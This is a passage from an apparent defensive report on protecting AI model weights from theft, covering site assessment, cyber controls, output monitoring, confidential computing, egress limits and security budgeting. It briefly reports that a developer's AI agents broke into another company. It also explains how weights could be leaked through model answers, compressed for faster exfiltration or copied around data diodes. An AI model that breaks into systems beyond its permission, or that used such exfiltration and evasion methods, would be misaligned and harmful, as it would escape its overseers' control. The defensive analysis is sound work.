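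Estimating the two probabilities in separate models and multiplying the results is a "now-discredited" practice, according to Matter and Rodriguez's slides. The course uses it only because proper simulations would take too long to teach. A plausible reason it was discredited is that the two estimates may describe different attackers. For example, six burglars might get through a wall quickly and be hard to arrest, while two might be slower and easier to arrest. Combining the pair's delay with the six burglars' strength gives a result that fits neither group. In practice, analysts use the path calculation to find the weak points, then work through detailed attacks on those points with experts, simulations or exercises. The 0.72 in the example is good enough for choosing which improvement to test, but it isn't the real chance of stopping a theft.

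### Decide what to add

Sandia rates a whole site by its weakest path. Suppose the example site also has a loading bay, where a sensor detects half of intruders when they still have 9 minutes to go. That path's effectiveness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the site's rating is also 0.40. The new barrier behind the main door doesn't change this rating, so the loading bay has to be improved first.

The Interagency Security Committee next compares the protection a site has with the protection it needs, separately for each kind of event. A building with medium protection against every event might face a very high risk of theft and hardly any risk of robbery. It would be spending too little on preventing theft and too much on preventing robbery, and the committee recommends moving resources from robbery to theft. This can mean removing protection, which owners are probably reluctant to do.

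When an agency can't reach the level of protection it needs, it must choose the highest level it can achieve. It must write down the risk it has accepted, the reason, the alternatives it considered and any later chance to close the gap. The committee suggests that headquarters approve the biggest gaps, such as those of two or more levels. The people responsible for the building have 90 days to answer a final assessment, with no extension.

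The committee distinguishes between measures the owner can't afford and measures the owner could afford but that would gain little. A new wall in a building whose lease ends next year would be an example of the second kind. With weights, the owner can often remove the target instead, by deleting a copy or restricting a site to encrypted files.

### What the US grid rule adds

Most physical assessments are private, but the US electricity industry has a mandatory one, and its rules and some of its costs are public. In April 2013, a sniper attack put a substation at Metcalf, California, out of action for almost a month and caused an estimated $15.4 million of damage (Davarikia, Barati and colleagues, 2019, *A Novel Approach in Strategic Planning of Power Networks Against Physical Attacks*). People in the industry generally credit the attack with prompting the rule that requires the assessment.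 In March 2014, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) noted that existing grid standards did not specifically require owners to protect against physical attack, and gave the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) 90 days to write one that did. FERC approved the resulting standard, CIP-014, that November.

According to FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), owners of the more important transmission stations and substations must identify which of them could, if damaged, cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures across a whole interconnected grid. Only those sites, and the main control centres that operate them, need a threat evaluation and a security plan. FERC left out power plants. For its cost estimates, it assumed that only 30 of the 357 registered transmission owners would have a critical site.

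An unaffiliated third party verifies the owner's list of critical sites, and an unaffiliated reviewer examines the threat evaluation and the security plan. The owner can reject their advice but must document why. FERC considered letting government authorities add sites to an owner's list but decided to rely on its audits instead. It also confirmed that owners have 120 days to develop a plan, and that the plan sets its own timetable for carrying out the measures. An owner can therefore comply for some time before a site becomes any safer.

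FERC estimated that the paperwork would cost the whole industry about $3.4 million over three years, including nearly $2.7 million in the first. For one owner with a critical site, it estimated $4,880 for the threat evaluation, $19,520 for the security plan and $18,812 for the outside review. Trade associations objected that one medium-sized utility expected to pay contractors about $270,000 for its transmission studies, the verification of its list, the threat analysis and help with the plan. FERC's figures for the same steps total about $28,000. FERC replied that it was estimating paperwork and not the cost of compliance, so the two figures don't really conflict. The utility's figure is probably the better guide to the price of a serious analysis, though neither figure includes the cost of fences, cameras or guards.

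The rule is being revised. Reports of attacks on substations had increased, and in December 2022 FERC told NERC to study whether the rule covers the right sites, whether its risk assessment is adequate, and whether every station on the main transmission system needs some minimum protection (Perman, 2025, *Project Update With PJM*). By October 2025 the drafting team was on its fourth draft. One of its aims was to make different owners' assessments reasonably consistent, which suggests that they had not been. In May 2026 the monitoring body for Texas was still using the existing version (Mejia, 2026, *2026 CMEP IP Risk Element*).

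AI developers could copy CIP-014's outside checks, especially the check on the list of sites, since an owner who overlooks a site never assesses it. They would need a different test for choosing sites, because CIP-014 selects those whose loss would do the most damage to the grid. For theft, the test is whether a site holds a readable copy of the weights, so the list would include a small office with one copy but not a huge data hall with none.

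### Four kinds of site

**An owned campus** is the easiest to assess, since the developer can measure everything and change most of it. The Interagency Security Committee notes that a measure at the campus perimeter can sometimes save repeating it at every building. It also calls for assessments during design, because late changes can be too expensive to make. The developer's offices need their own analysis, because staff will keep handling sensitive systems from city buildings with different neighbours and guards. In *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5, says it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centres.

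**Leased cloud space** is harder to assess because the provider controls the floor plan, the alarm records and the guards, and the developer can't calculate effectiveness from marketing material. The developer can ask for the few facts that matter, which are the response time in the last drill, how long the barriers past each sensor would delay an intruder, how often testers got in, and which of the provider's staff and contractors can open the racks. If the provider will only say that it has guards and cameras, the developer can't tell whether they would stop an intruder in time.

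**Colocation** puts other companies' staff inside the outer defences. In the worked example, a neighbouring tenant's technician walks through the gate and the door with a valid badge and sets off neither sensor. Suppose the developer's cage has a sensor that detects 95 percent of break-ins and leaves 3 minutes to respond. An 8-minute response is too late, so effectiveness against the technician is zero, compared with 0.72 against an outsider at the same site. A guard in the hall who arrives within 2 minutes raises effectiveness against the technician to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

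In a colocation site, a neighbouring tenant may not need to open a developer's cage to attack it, because equipment placed a few feet away can pick up signals. A short-term contractor who replaces parts for several tenants could also fit an altered one. The Interagency Security Committee advises against putting a tenant that needs high security into a building with low security, because either that tenant accepts too little protection or its neighbours pay for more than they need. The committee also wants a risk assessment before anyone moves in. Private colocation operators have no such rule and rent to customers with very different needs, so a developer with frontier weights should probably rent a whole hall or keep the weights somewhere else.

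**A site in a conflict region** faces attackers whom guards cannot stop. Neutralisation is close to zero against a missile or a drone, however good the fence, so the developer's real protection is a second copy of the weights elsewhere. Theft becomes a risk if soldiers seize the building. RAND's experts thought a military takeover feasible only for OC5, but an army already fighting nearby would need much less preparation. Sandia's formula also assumes that the response force is on the owner's side. If the local police answer to a government that wants the weights, a faster response makes theft more likely. The committee advises looking for another location if a site's remaining risk is unacceptable. For weights, this could mean keeping the building but running only models there whose theft the developer could tolerate.

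### Which attacks threaten the weights

An attack threatens the weights if someone ends up with a readable copy or a lasting way to get one. Most violence against a site, such as gunfire like that at Metcalf, would not have that result.

| Attack | Main loss | When it also threatens weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gunfire, arson or drones against power or cooling | Equipment and computing time | Evacuation or emergency repairs give strangers access to the machines |
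| Break-in at a data hall | Whatever the intruders take or damage | The drives are readable, or the intruders leave a device behind |
| Threats or violence against an office or its staff | People's safety and working days | Somebody forces an employee with access to help |
| Seizure of the site | The building and its hardware | Readable weights or their keys are still inside |

The right-hand column is a reason to look more closely at attacks that seem meant only to disrupt operations. A fire at the generators, for example, might be a diversion. Sandia's list of ways through a site includes emergency exits and evacuation areas, and its scenario exercises consider attackers who divert part of the guard force.

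The best publicly documented losses of weights, such as the one at Fireworks AI, involved no violence. Thiergart also mentions a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design. The case didn't involve weights, but it illustrates that guarding a building offers limited protection against people who are allowed inside. She expects sabotage to become more attractive as AI systems take over more AI research, since a delay of weeks could then decide who leads. If she is right, attacks on operations will become more common.

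### How assessments go wrong

A checklist does not test a site against an attacker. An inspector who confirms that the example site has a fence alarm, a door alarm and guards will pass it without asking whether the guards can arrive in time, and so will not discover that the door alarm is useless. A checklist is useful before an assessor has visited, which is why federal agencies use a standard set of measures in new leases and construction. But the 2024 edition of the committee's process limits the use of that set, as CISA's *ISC Updates to the Risk Management Process* (2024) notes, and once an assessment exists, its findings replace the set.

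An assessment can become outdated even if nothing at the site changes. Suppose the nearest guard post closes, and the response time at the original example site rises from 8 minutes to 11. The fence alarm leaves only 10 minutes, so neither sensor gives enough warning to count, and effectiveness falls from 0.72 to zero. With the 3-minute barrier in place, the fence alarm would leave 13 minutes and effectiveness would stay at 0.72, which is a better argument for the barrier than the original gain of 0.08. Some Sandia software treats delay and response times as uncertain, which shows how close a site is to such a drop.

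Federal agencies reassess buildings at Levels I and II every five years and the rest every three, and consider a fresh review when important tenants move in or out. That schedule seems slow for AI sites, where a hall that held test equipment in spring may hold the developer's best model by autumn without guards at the gate noticing the change. The arrival of new weights should trigger a review regardless of the schedule.

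A landlord may refuse to let a developer time the guards, inspect a shared wall or fit a stronger door, perhaps for the other tenants' sake. The Interagency Security Committee prefers that assessors visit existing buildings. When a landlord turns down a security measure, the agency that arranged the lease must tell the people responsible for the building, who must then find another measure or record the risk they are accepting. The committee also says that planners may sometimes have to assume complete vulnerability, though it is discussing buildings not yet built.

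The same assumption suits a building that the developer isn't allowed to inspect. Untested sensors and untimed responses count as zero. This will often be too pessimistic, since a landlord with excellent guards may also have a strict confidentiality policy. But it gives the landlord a reason to share its drill results, and it stops the developer from treating a refusal as good news. If the score is unacceptable and the landlord still won't help, the developer can encrypt the weights so that the landlord's staff cannot read them, or move them out when the lease allows.

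## What protection every copy needs against remote attack

Every usable copy of a model needs the same digital protection, because a remote attacker needs to steal only one. Guards and locks can vary from building to building.

Suppose a developer holds five copies. Four are on well-run systems, each with a 2 percent chance of remote theft in a year. The fifth is on an old test server, where the chance is 20 percent. The chance of losing at least one copy is about 26 percent. Spending to halve the risk on the four good systems lowers this only to 23 percent. Bringing the test server up to the standard of the others lowers it to 10 percent, and deleting that copy lowers it to 8 percent. These figures assume that thefts of different copies are independent. The test server matters even more if the thief picks the easiest target.

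Few developers run all copies of their weights on the same type of hardware. By late 2025 Anthropic was using Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips across three cloud companies, and each type of chip has a different security design, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. A cyber baseline therefore has to specify the protection every copy needs on any hardware, and the developer has to keep weights off chips that cannot provide it.

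Cloud companies operate much of this hardware, so the developer also has to include the baseline in its contracts with them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft treats security as a responsibility that operators, tenants and model owners share, but covers the operators' duties in more detail. Private companies don't currently have to follow it, although earlier NIST documents have been included in procurement rules and contracts.

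### RAND's proposal for SL3

SL3 is a reasonable minimum because it should stop criminal groups and insiders, who threaten every copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have publicly committed to protecting their weights against these attackers, while others have made no public security commitments.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, or specific security requirements, for reaching SL3. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, which many US federal contractors already have to follow. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In 2024, only 13 of RAND's original 38 vectors gave OC3 attackers at least a 60 percent chance of success, so RAND must have raised its estimates since then or be using a lower threshold for "highly feasible."

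RAND designed the list so that a developer could work through it in stages, with a planning target of six to twelve months. A developer with copies spread over several clouds may well take longer. Thiergart and colleagues based their SL5 draft on the same NIST catalogue and wrote it as additions and changes to existing requirements, so a developer that organises its SL3 work by NIST control should be able to build on that work for SL5 later.

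An owner can see how much of the work is physical by sorting the 262 controls by family. Each NIST control has a two-letter code for its family, such as AC for access control or PE for physical and environmental protection. PE is the only one of the full catalogue's twenty families that is mainly about premises. The SL5 draft specifies controls in ten families, including PE.

Even so, the number of PE controls understates the physical work. Thiergart and colleagues put their rules for constructing the building in a separate section because the NIST catalogue has no direct equivalent. They also list the hardware that limits outgoing data under communications, and their rules on who may enter sensitive rooms unescorted under personnel security.

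As with RAND's 2024 measures, the number of controls does not indicate their cost. Guarding one door around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year, more than four full-time jobs, while checking the access list every quarter might take a manager two days. An owner can use the count by family to see which teams have work to do and whether anyone has forgotten an area, but should price each control separately.

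### Limiting who and what can reach the weights

**Fewer copies.** The developer first searches for every copy, including backups and versions saved during training. It deletes those nobody needs, moves the rest to a few central systems, and blocks new copies elsewhere. In the example above, deleting the weakest copy reduced the risk more than any other option, and it costs almost nothing unless someone is using that copy.

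Under **two-person approval**, an engineer who wants to move the weights must submit a request that names the file, the destination and the reason, and a colleague reviews it from a separate account. The system issues a credential only if the colleague approves. The credential works for that one transfer and soon expires, and the system records the transfer in a log that neither person can edit. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of corrupting or impersonating any one engineer, the chance of doing it to two is 4 percent if the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, since the same convincing email may fool both. The rule also gives very little protection if the colleague approves everything, or if an administrator can switch it off alone.

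**Device and software restrictions.** Device restrictions let only the developer's managed machines connect to the systems that hold weights, and software restrictions control which programs can run there. The developer tests each program, then uses a secret key to attach a digital signature computed from the program's contents. The server checks the signature before running a program and refuses any that is unsigned or has changed since it was signed. An intruder who gets onto the server therefore can't simply run their own copying software.

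Thiergart and colleagues apply this strictly in what they call weight enclaves, isolated systems that run only the minimum software needed to work with the weights. They also note that an attacker may be able to combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data, and that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

### Monitoring

Monitoring software compares what people and programs do with what their jobs require. A server that answers customers loads the weights when it starts and rarely needs to send them to another machine. If it does, the software logs the transfer and alerts an analyst, who can cut the connection. As with a fence alarm, the alert helps only if somebody can act before the theft is complete.

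An intruder who controls the machines that answer customers can also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defence that checks whether the model would plausibly have produced each answer. It recommends combining these checks with limits on outgoing data, identity checks on users, and a rule that the server may send messages only in reply to requests.

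Checking millions of a model's answers for leaked weights will eventually produce a false alarm unless the test accounts for the repeated checks. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) presents a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long it runs. In trials on four models, the test quickly caught every attacker who did not know the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. Some attackers who knew the seed and leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token were still undetected after 250 responses.

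At 0.03 bits per token, leaking one uncompressed terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, so the checks make bulk theft through the model's answers very slow. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would fit in fewer than 9,000 tokens, and the paper acknowledges that slow leaks can still carry small secrets.

### Confidential computing

Encryption on a drive protects weights only while nobody is using them. To run the model, an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into its memory, where anyone who controls the server can read them. Confidential computing closes this gap with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot look into. In outline, it works like this:

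1. The weights reach the server in encrypted form.
2. The processor produces a signed statement of exactly which software is running in the protected area. Engineers call this attestation.
3. A separate key service compares the statement with a list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The processor decrypts and uses the weights inside the protected area, and encrypts anything sensitive before it leaves.

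Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, says the approach lets a model run in a cloud without its owner having to trust the cloud provider. Anthropic, which wrote a paper on the approach with Irregular, describes it as one part of its wider effort to secure its models.

Measured slowdowns from confidential computing vary a good deal. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that Nvidia's H100 chips handled 4 to 8 percent fewer requests in confidential mode, with smaller losses for larger jobs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent on newer chips after careful configuration, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Their employer, Confidential.ai, has an obvious interest in a low figure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA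 H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly stable loss, but also that a larger model can reach its capacity with fewer simultaneous users than without protection.

A developer that needs the output of 10,000 unprotected processors would have to buy about 300 more if protection reduces output by 3 percent, 870 more if it reduces output by 8 percent, and 5,400 more if it reduces output by 35 percent. The extra processors would probably appear in the accounts as computing, even though the developer bought them for security. An engineer who can configure the system properly is clearly worth the money.

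Confidential computing protects less than its description suggests against an attacker with physical access to the machine. Thiergart and colleagues point out that makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to protect against, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. Support also varies among suppliers, and Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing when Jang wrote.

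For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among ways to improve AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where cheaper projects such as standards for hired testers and incident response plans ranked higher.

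### Egress limits and compression

An egress limit works even if the intruder has defeated everything else on the server. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts it. The time a thief needs is

$$T = \frac{M}{c \times B},$$

where $M$ is the size of the weights in bits, $c$ is how many times smaller the thief can make them, and $B$ is the limit in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 10 megabits a second, sending it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. Fourfold compression cuts that to 2.3 days.

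The table also shows the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed, assuming an invented 10 percent chance each day that defenders spot the theft.

| Compression | Data to send | Time at 10 megabits a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 GB | 9.3 days | 38% |
| 4 times | 250 GB | 2.3 days | 78% |
| 16 times | 62.5 GB | 14 hours | 94% |
| 100 times | 10 GB | 2.2 hours | 99% |

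The last two rows come from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Companies commonly compress models two to four times to run them more cheaply, and the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept a copy that needs some further training before it works, and that training costs far less than training a model from scratch. Brown and colleagues estimate that a thief could therefore compress a model 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, and that thefts that would have taken months could take days.

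The evidence for 16-fold compression is much stronger than the evidence for 100-fold. The researchers compressed a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual weights) about 16 times, and after repair its score on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percent. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed somewhat less and repaired with far less data, scored 48.5 percent on the same test, where guessing scores 25 percent. The higher compression figures rest partly on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights stayed close to the originals under heavy compression. This is encouraging for a thief but does not prove that the repaired model would work as well. Frontier models are much larger still, and the researchers found signs that larger models compress more easily.

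Brown and colleagues also tested three kinds of defence: making the weights harder to compress, making them harder for an intruder to find, and hiding a forensic watermark in them that would show where a stolen copy came from. They favour the watermark because it is cheap and fairly robust, but it does not stop a theft. It might deter a company that wants to sell a service based on the stolen model, but probably not a state agency that would use it in secret.

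An owner should therefore set the limit by the size of the compressed weights. If a thief can compress the weights 100-fold, making the theft take 9.3 days requires a limit of 100 kilobits a second instead of 10 megabits. The owner also has to add up the limits across sites, because an intruder who has reached ten sites with a 10-megabit limit each can take out 100 megabits a second.

Ten megabits a second carries roughly 300,000 tokens of text every second but far less voice or video, so whether customers can accept such a limit depends on what the model produces. Offering video replies therefore means widening the connection that a thief would use. Brown and colleagues include a video service among their scenarios. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress its legitimate traffic and tighten the limit, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests. The paper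 also suggests that the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply.

### When carrying a drive becomes easier

Brown and colleagues assume that the thief cannot plug a drive into the server. If the thief can, a network limit looks much less decisive. At the earlier rate of two gigabytes a second, copying a terabyte to a drive takes just over eight minutes, compared with 9.3 days over the 10-megabit connection. Tightening the limit to 100 kilobits a second would stretch the network theft to about two and a half years but would not slow copying to the drive.

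The limit still reduces total risk, but a determined attacker who can no longer use the network will try the other routes, so the same sites should also have some physical protections. The cheapest are to disable the ports that accept drives, encrypt installed drives, and record every drive that enters or leaves the room.

Strict limits on outgoing data also create legitimate reasons to carry drives. In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, any transfer too large for an enclave's outgoing connection has to travel on encrypted physical media. A developer that trains a model across several sites might then have couriers carrying drives every day, though the draft treats this as speculative and warns that training across sites may prove infeasible. Each courier adds a physical route to theft, but a stolen encrypted drive is useless without the key. Keys need separate protection from the weights because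 they are small enough to leak through the network despite the limit.

### A data centre designed as one system

In August 2026, RAND proposed a secure inference data centre, an SL5 design for running trained models that combines physical and digital protection from the start. It separates systems into partitions connected by one-way data diodes. RAND would also use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most sensitive parts, and the rules by which partitions exchange data, meet their specifications.

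Physical and cyber protection depend on each other in such a building. A technician who can reach the cabling can bypass a data diode by plugging in another cable, so the diode's protection depends on controlling who enters. Guards have an easier job when the software rarely changes and few people need to come in.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes one way to plan a data center's protection against state attackers. The method comes from safety engineering. It starts with the losses an owner cannot accept and works back to the controls that would prevent them. Comer and Young report that only specialists could refine the results accurately, and that teams need a facilitator if they depart much from the standard procedure. Security and facilities staff would need to do this work together before anyone orders equipment.

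RAND says developers could build such a centre today with proven technology, but it accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. A developer could not move a busy public service into one without changing what it offers customers. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, and there will probably be no dependable price until those are done.

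Thiergart and colleagues say that suitable buildings take years to plan and that chip makers need years to add security features. Their task force wants developers to have the option, by 2028 or 2029, of reaching SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer that might want that option has to pay for some physical preparation well before it needs the protection, but it can put the SL3 baseline in place within about a year.

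### Costs that are not purchases

A developer can roughly estimate the cost of lost research time. For a developer with 500 researchers whose time is worth $1 million each per year, losing 2 percent of that time to approvals, locked-down devices and slower transfers would cost $10 million a year, nearly as much as the $12 million of cyber protection in the earlier example. Losing 10 percent would cost $50 million. RAND's experts disagreed about the size of the delay, so a developer should measure it, for example by timing a sample of routine tasks before and after each change.

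Most researchers can use a model through an interface that returns answers. Those who study mechanistic interpretability need direct access to the weights, as Thiergart and colleagues recognise, because they try to work out from a model's internal numbers how it produces its answers. Shortening access lists indiscriminately would therefore particularly hinder people whose work may help make models safer. Bringing their tools into the enclave avoids this, but requires testing and signing every new tool.

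Testing and signing also delay security fixes. Once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and each extra day of testing gives them more time to exploit it. A developer with tightly controlled software needs a quicker procedure for urgent fixes, which should still require two approvers.

At least one frontier developer has accepted delays for security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and that its new safety requirements slow model releases. OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A training cluster without an internet connection is also harder to steal from, so part of the delay serves to prevent theft as well as to contain models. A developer that attributed the whole delay to either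 purpose would overstate how much that purpose slows its work.

A developer can also limit the burden by applying the strictest rules only to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an owner might reasonably aim for the fourth level of protection for its weights and only the second for its research ideas. Researchers could then talk to each other and publish much as before, while the people who handle the weight files work under the strictest rules.

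## How to divide the budget

After listing the routes to its weights, assessing its sites and pricing a cyber baseline, an owner will usually want more protection than it can afford. It has to decide how much to spend in total and how to divide the money among the routes. Economists have a standard model for setting the total. How to divide it depends mainly on whether attackers look at the defences before choosing a route.

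### How much to spend in total

The best-known model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Active Cyber (2026) reports that 2025 was the paper's most-cited year.

The model covers one firm, one set of information and one period. An attack comes with probability $t$. If the firm buys no further security, the attack succeeds with probability $v$, the vulnerability, and costs the firm $\lambda$. Gordon and Loeb write $L$ for $t\lambda$, so the expected loss without further spending is $vL$. If the firm spends $z$ on security, the chance that an attack succeeds becomes $S(z, v)$. They make three assumptions about this function:

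- Information that no attack could breach stays safe whatever the firm spends.
- Spending nothing leaves the chance at $v$.
- Every extra dollar lowers the chance, but by less than the dollar before it, and the chance approaches zero without reaching it.

The firm's net benefit is the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

$$[v - S(z,v)]L - z.$$

This is largest at the spending $z^*$ for which

$$-S_z(z^*, v)\,L = 1,$$

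where $S_z$ is the rate at which the chance changes with spending. At that point the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, and any further dollar saves less than it costs.

Suppose the potential loss $L$ is $400,000, the vulnerability is 50 percent, and $100,000 of security would halve the chance of a breach. On one of the curves that Gordon and Loeb study, the firm should spend $41,421. This lowers the chance of a breach from 50 to about 35 percent and the expected loss from $200,000 to about $141,000. The best spending is about 21 percent of the original expected loss, even though much of the risk remains.

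Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds $1/e$, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss for two families of curves, $v/(\alpha z+1)^\beta$ and $v^{\alpha z+1}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much protection a dollar buys. The same bound holds for the exponential curve $S = ve^{-kz}$, where it is easiest to derive. The best amount to spend on this curve is $\ln(kvL)/k$, which as a share of the expected loss is $\ln(u)/u$, with $u = kvL$. This share is largest when $u = e$, where it equals $1/e$.

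The second family oddly implies that highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one value of $\alpha$, Gordon and Loeb find that spending is worthwhile only for vulnerabilities between about 0.1 and 0.7. This makes sense if attacks come at a fixed rate, as the model assumes, but it would be dangerous advice against a thief who looks for the worst-protected copy.

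The model has other limits. Gordon and Loeb say they do not intend it for catastrophic losses, because a firm facing one would pay extra for safety. Its formula also counts only the firm's own losses. Most importantly, although the model can help a developer set a total, Gordon and Loeb say it gives no guidance on dividing money between information security and the protection of other assets.

### Where the 37 percent bound fails

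People often state the bound more broadly than the proof allows. Gordon and Loeb's own school, the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), wrote that it rarely pays to invest more than 37 percent of the expected loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) keeps the bound restricted to the two families of curves. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound holds for every curve that meets their assumptions.

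The rule that a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security does not always hold. According to Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Kjell Hausken gave the first counterexamples. He replaced the assumption that each dollar buys less protection than the one before with alternatives such as an S-shaped curve, on which the first dollars do little and later ones do much more. The firm then has to spend a good deal before it gains much, and this can be worthwhile even at well over 37 percent of the expected loss.

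One could object that Hausken changed the model, so Willemson looked for a counterexample that meets the original assumptions. He started from threats that a firm can remove completely for a finite sum $b$, with the curve

$$S = v\left(1 - \frac{z}{b}\right)^k \text{ for } z < b, \text{ and } 0 \text{ afterwards}.$$

With $k$ above 2, the optimal spending can come close to 50 percent of the expected loss, and a small change to the tail of the curve makes it satisfy every original assumption. If one also drops a technical condition on the curve's smoothness, $k$ can be close to 1 and optimal spending can approach 100 percent of the expected loss. The chance of a breach then falls in almost a straight line as spending rises. Each dollar reduces that chance by nearly as much as the one before, so a firm that gains from the first dollar should keep spending until the risk is almost gone.

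Developers can remove some risks completely for a finite sum, for example by deleting a forgotten copy of the weights or moving a copy out of a colocation hall. The 37 percent figure is therefore not a reason to avoid paying for such measures.

Optimal security spending can also be higher when a model includes an attacker who responds to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the model with only a defender underestimates the spending needed for broad ranges of vulnerability. In its two-sided model, a defender may rationally spend up to the full potential loss.

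On any smooth curve with diminishing returns, the firm should still stop spending when another dollar saves less than a dollar.

### Two rules for dividing the money

Suppose the total budget is fixed and the owner has several routes to defend. Let $x_i$ be the spending on route $i$, and let $p_i(x_i)$ be the chance that an attempt along that route succeeds.

If attacks arrive at fixed rates, with $r_i$ attempts a year along route $i$, the owner should minimise the expected number of thefts, the sum of $r_i p_i(x_i)$ over all routes. Each dollar should go wherever it lowers that sum the most. When the budget runs out, the last dollar spent on each funded route will have lowered the sum by the same amount, and a first dollar on any unfunded route would have lowered it by less. This is the Gordon–Loeb condition applied to several routes at once, except that spending stops when the budget runs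 out.

If the attacker instead looks at the defences and picks the easiest route, only the largest $p_i$ matters. The owner should spend on the easiest route until it is as hard as the next easiest, then on both together, and so on. When the money runs out, all the funded routes are equally hard, and the unfunded ones are at least as hard.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares spending against chance events with spending against a deliberate attacker, using a model in which money has a linear effect at each site. In this model, the best policy against chance events concentrates money on the sites where it does the most good, while the best policy against an attacker spreads money to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site a share in proportion to its risk.

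The rule for an attacker who chooses where to strike assumes that the owner spends first and the attacker sees that spending before choosing. This is realistic for walls and guards, which take months to put in place. When both sides choose at once, the solution can involve complicated randomising, but *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* shows that there is always a very simple solution when the defender goes first.

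Owners can still benefit from randomising the resources they can move. Security games are models in which a defender commits to a strategy first and an attacker responds. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (Liu, Di and colleagues, 2019) reports that such models have been used to set random checkpoints at Los Angeles International Airport and patrol schedules for the US Coast Guard. An owner could similarly randomise unannounced inspections or visits by a team of hired testers that covers several sites, but not fixed defences such as fences.

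Real developers face both kinds of attacker. Criminals who try stolen passwords on thousands of companies attack at a roughly fixed rate, while a state agency that wants a particular model will choose its route. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) covers a case where a threat is partly deliberate and partly not, using the example of bioterrorism and natural epidemics. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) mentions an intermediate attacker, who knows which targets are valuable but cannot see which ones the owner has defended.

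### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has $100 million to spend and stores its weights at a leased site and a guarded campus. All the numbers here are invented. The table shows the chance that an attempt succeeds along each route, with spending in millions of dollars.

| Route | Chance of success | With no new spending | Spending that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attack on any copy | $0.6e^{-x/50}$ | 60% | $34.7 million |
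| Physical theft at the leased site | $0.3e^{-a/10}$ | 30% | $6.9 million |
| Physical theft at the campus | $0.1e^{-b/10}$ | 10% | $6.9 million |

If an attacker makes one attempt along the easiest route, the first $34.7 million all goes to remote protection, because the remote route is the easiest until its chance of success falls to 30 percent. After that, protection of the remote route and the leased site has to improve together. Remote protection then needs $5 for every $1 at the leased site, because the attacker's chance of success falls a fifth as fast per dollar on the remote route.

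The remaining $65.3 million therefore splits into $54.4 million for remote protection and $10.9 million for the leased site. This brings the totals to about $89 million for remote protection, $11 million for the leased site and nothing for the campus. The attacker now has a 10.1 percent chance of success by either funded route. The chance at the campus was already 10 percent, so spending money there would not have helped. The campus would start to receive money once the budget rose just above $100.6 million.

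Now suppose attacks come at fixed rates of one remote attempt a year and one physical attempt at each site every ten years. The best split is about $95 million for remote protection, $5 million for the leased site and again nothing for the campus. The last million spent on remote protection, like the last million spent on the leased site, reduces the expected number of thefts by about 0.0018 a year, while the first million at the campus would reduce it by only 0.001.

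These two splits look alike but perform very differently if the owner plans for the wrong attacker. The next table includes two cruder splits for comparison.

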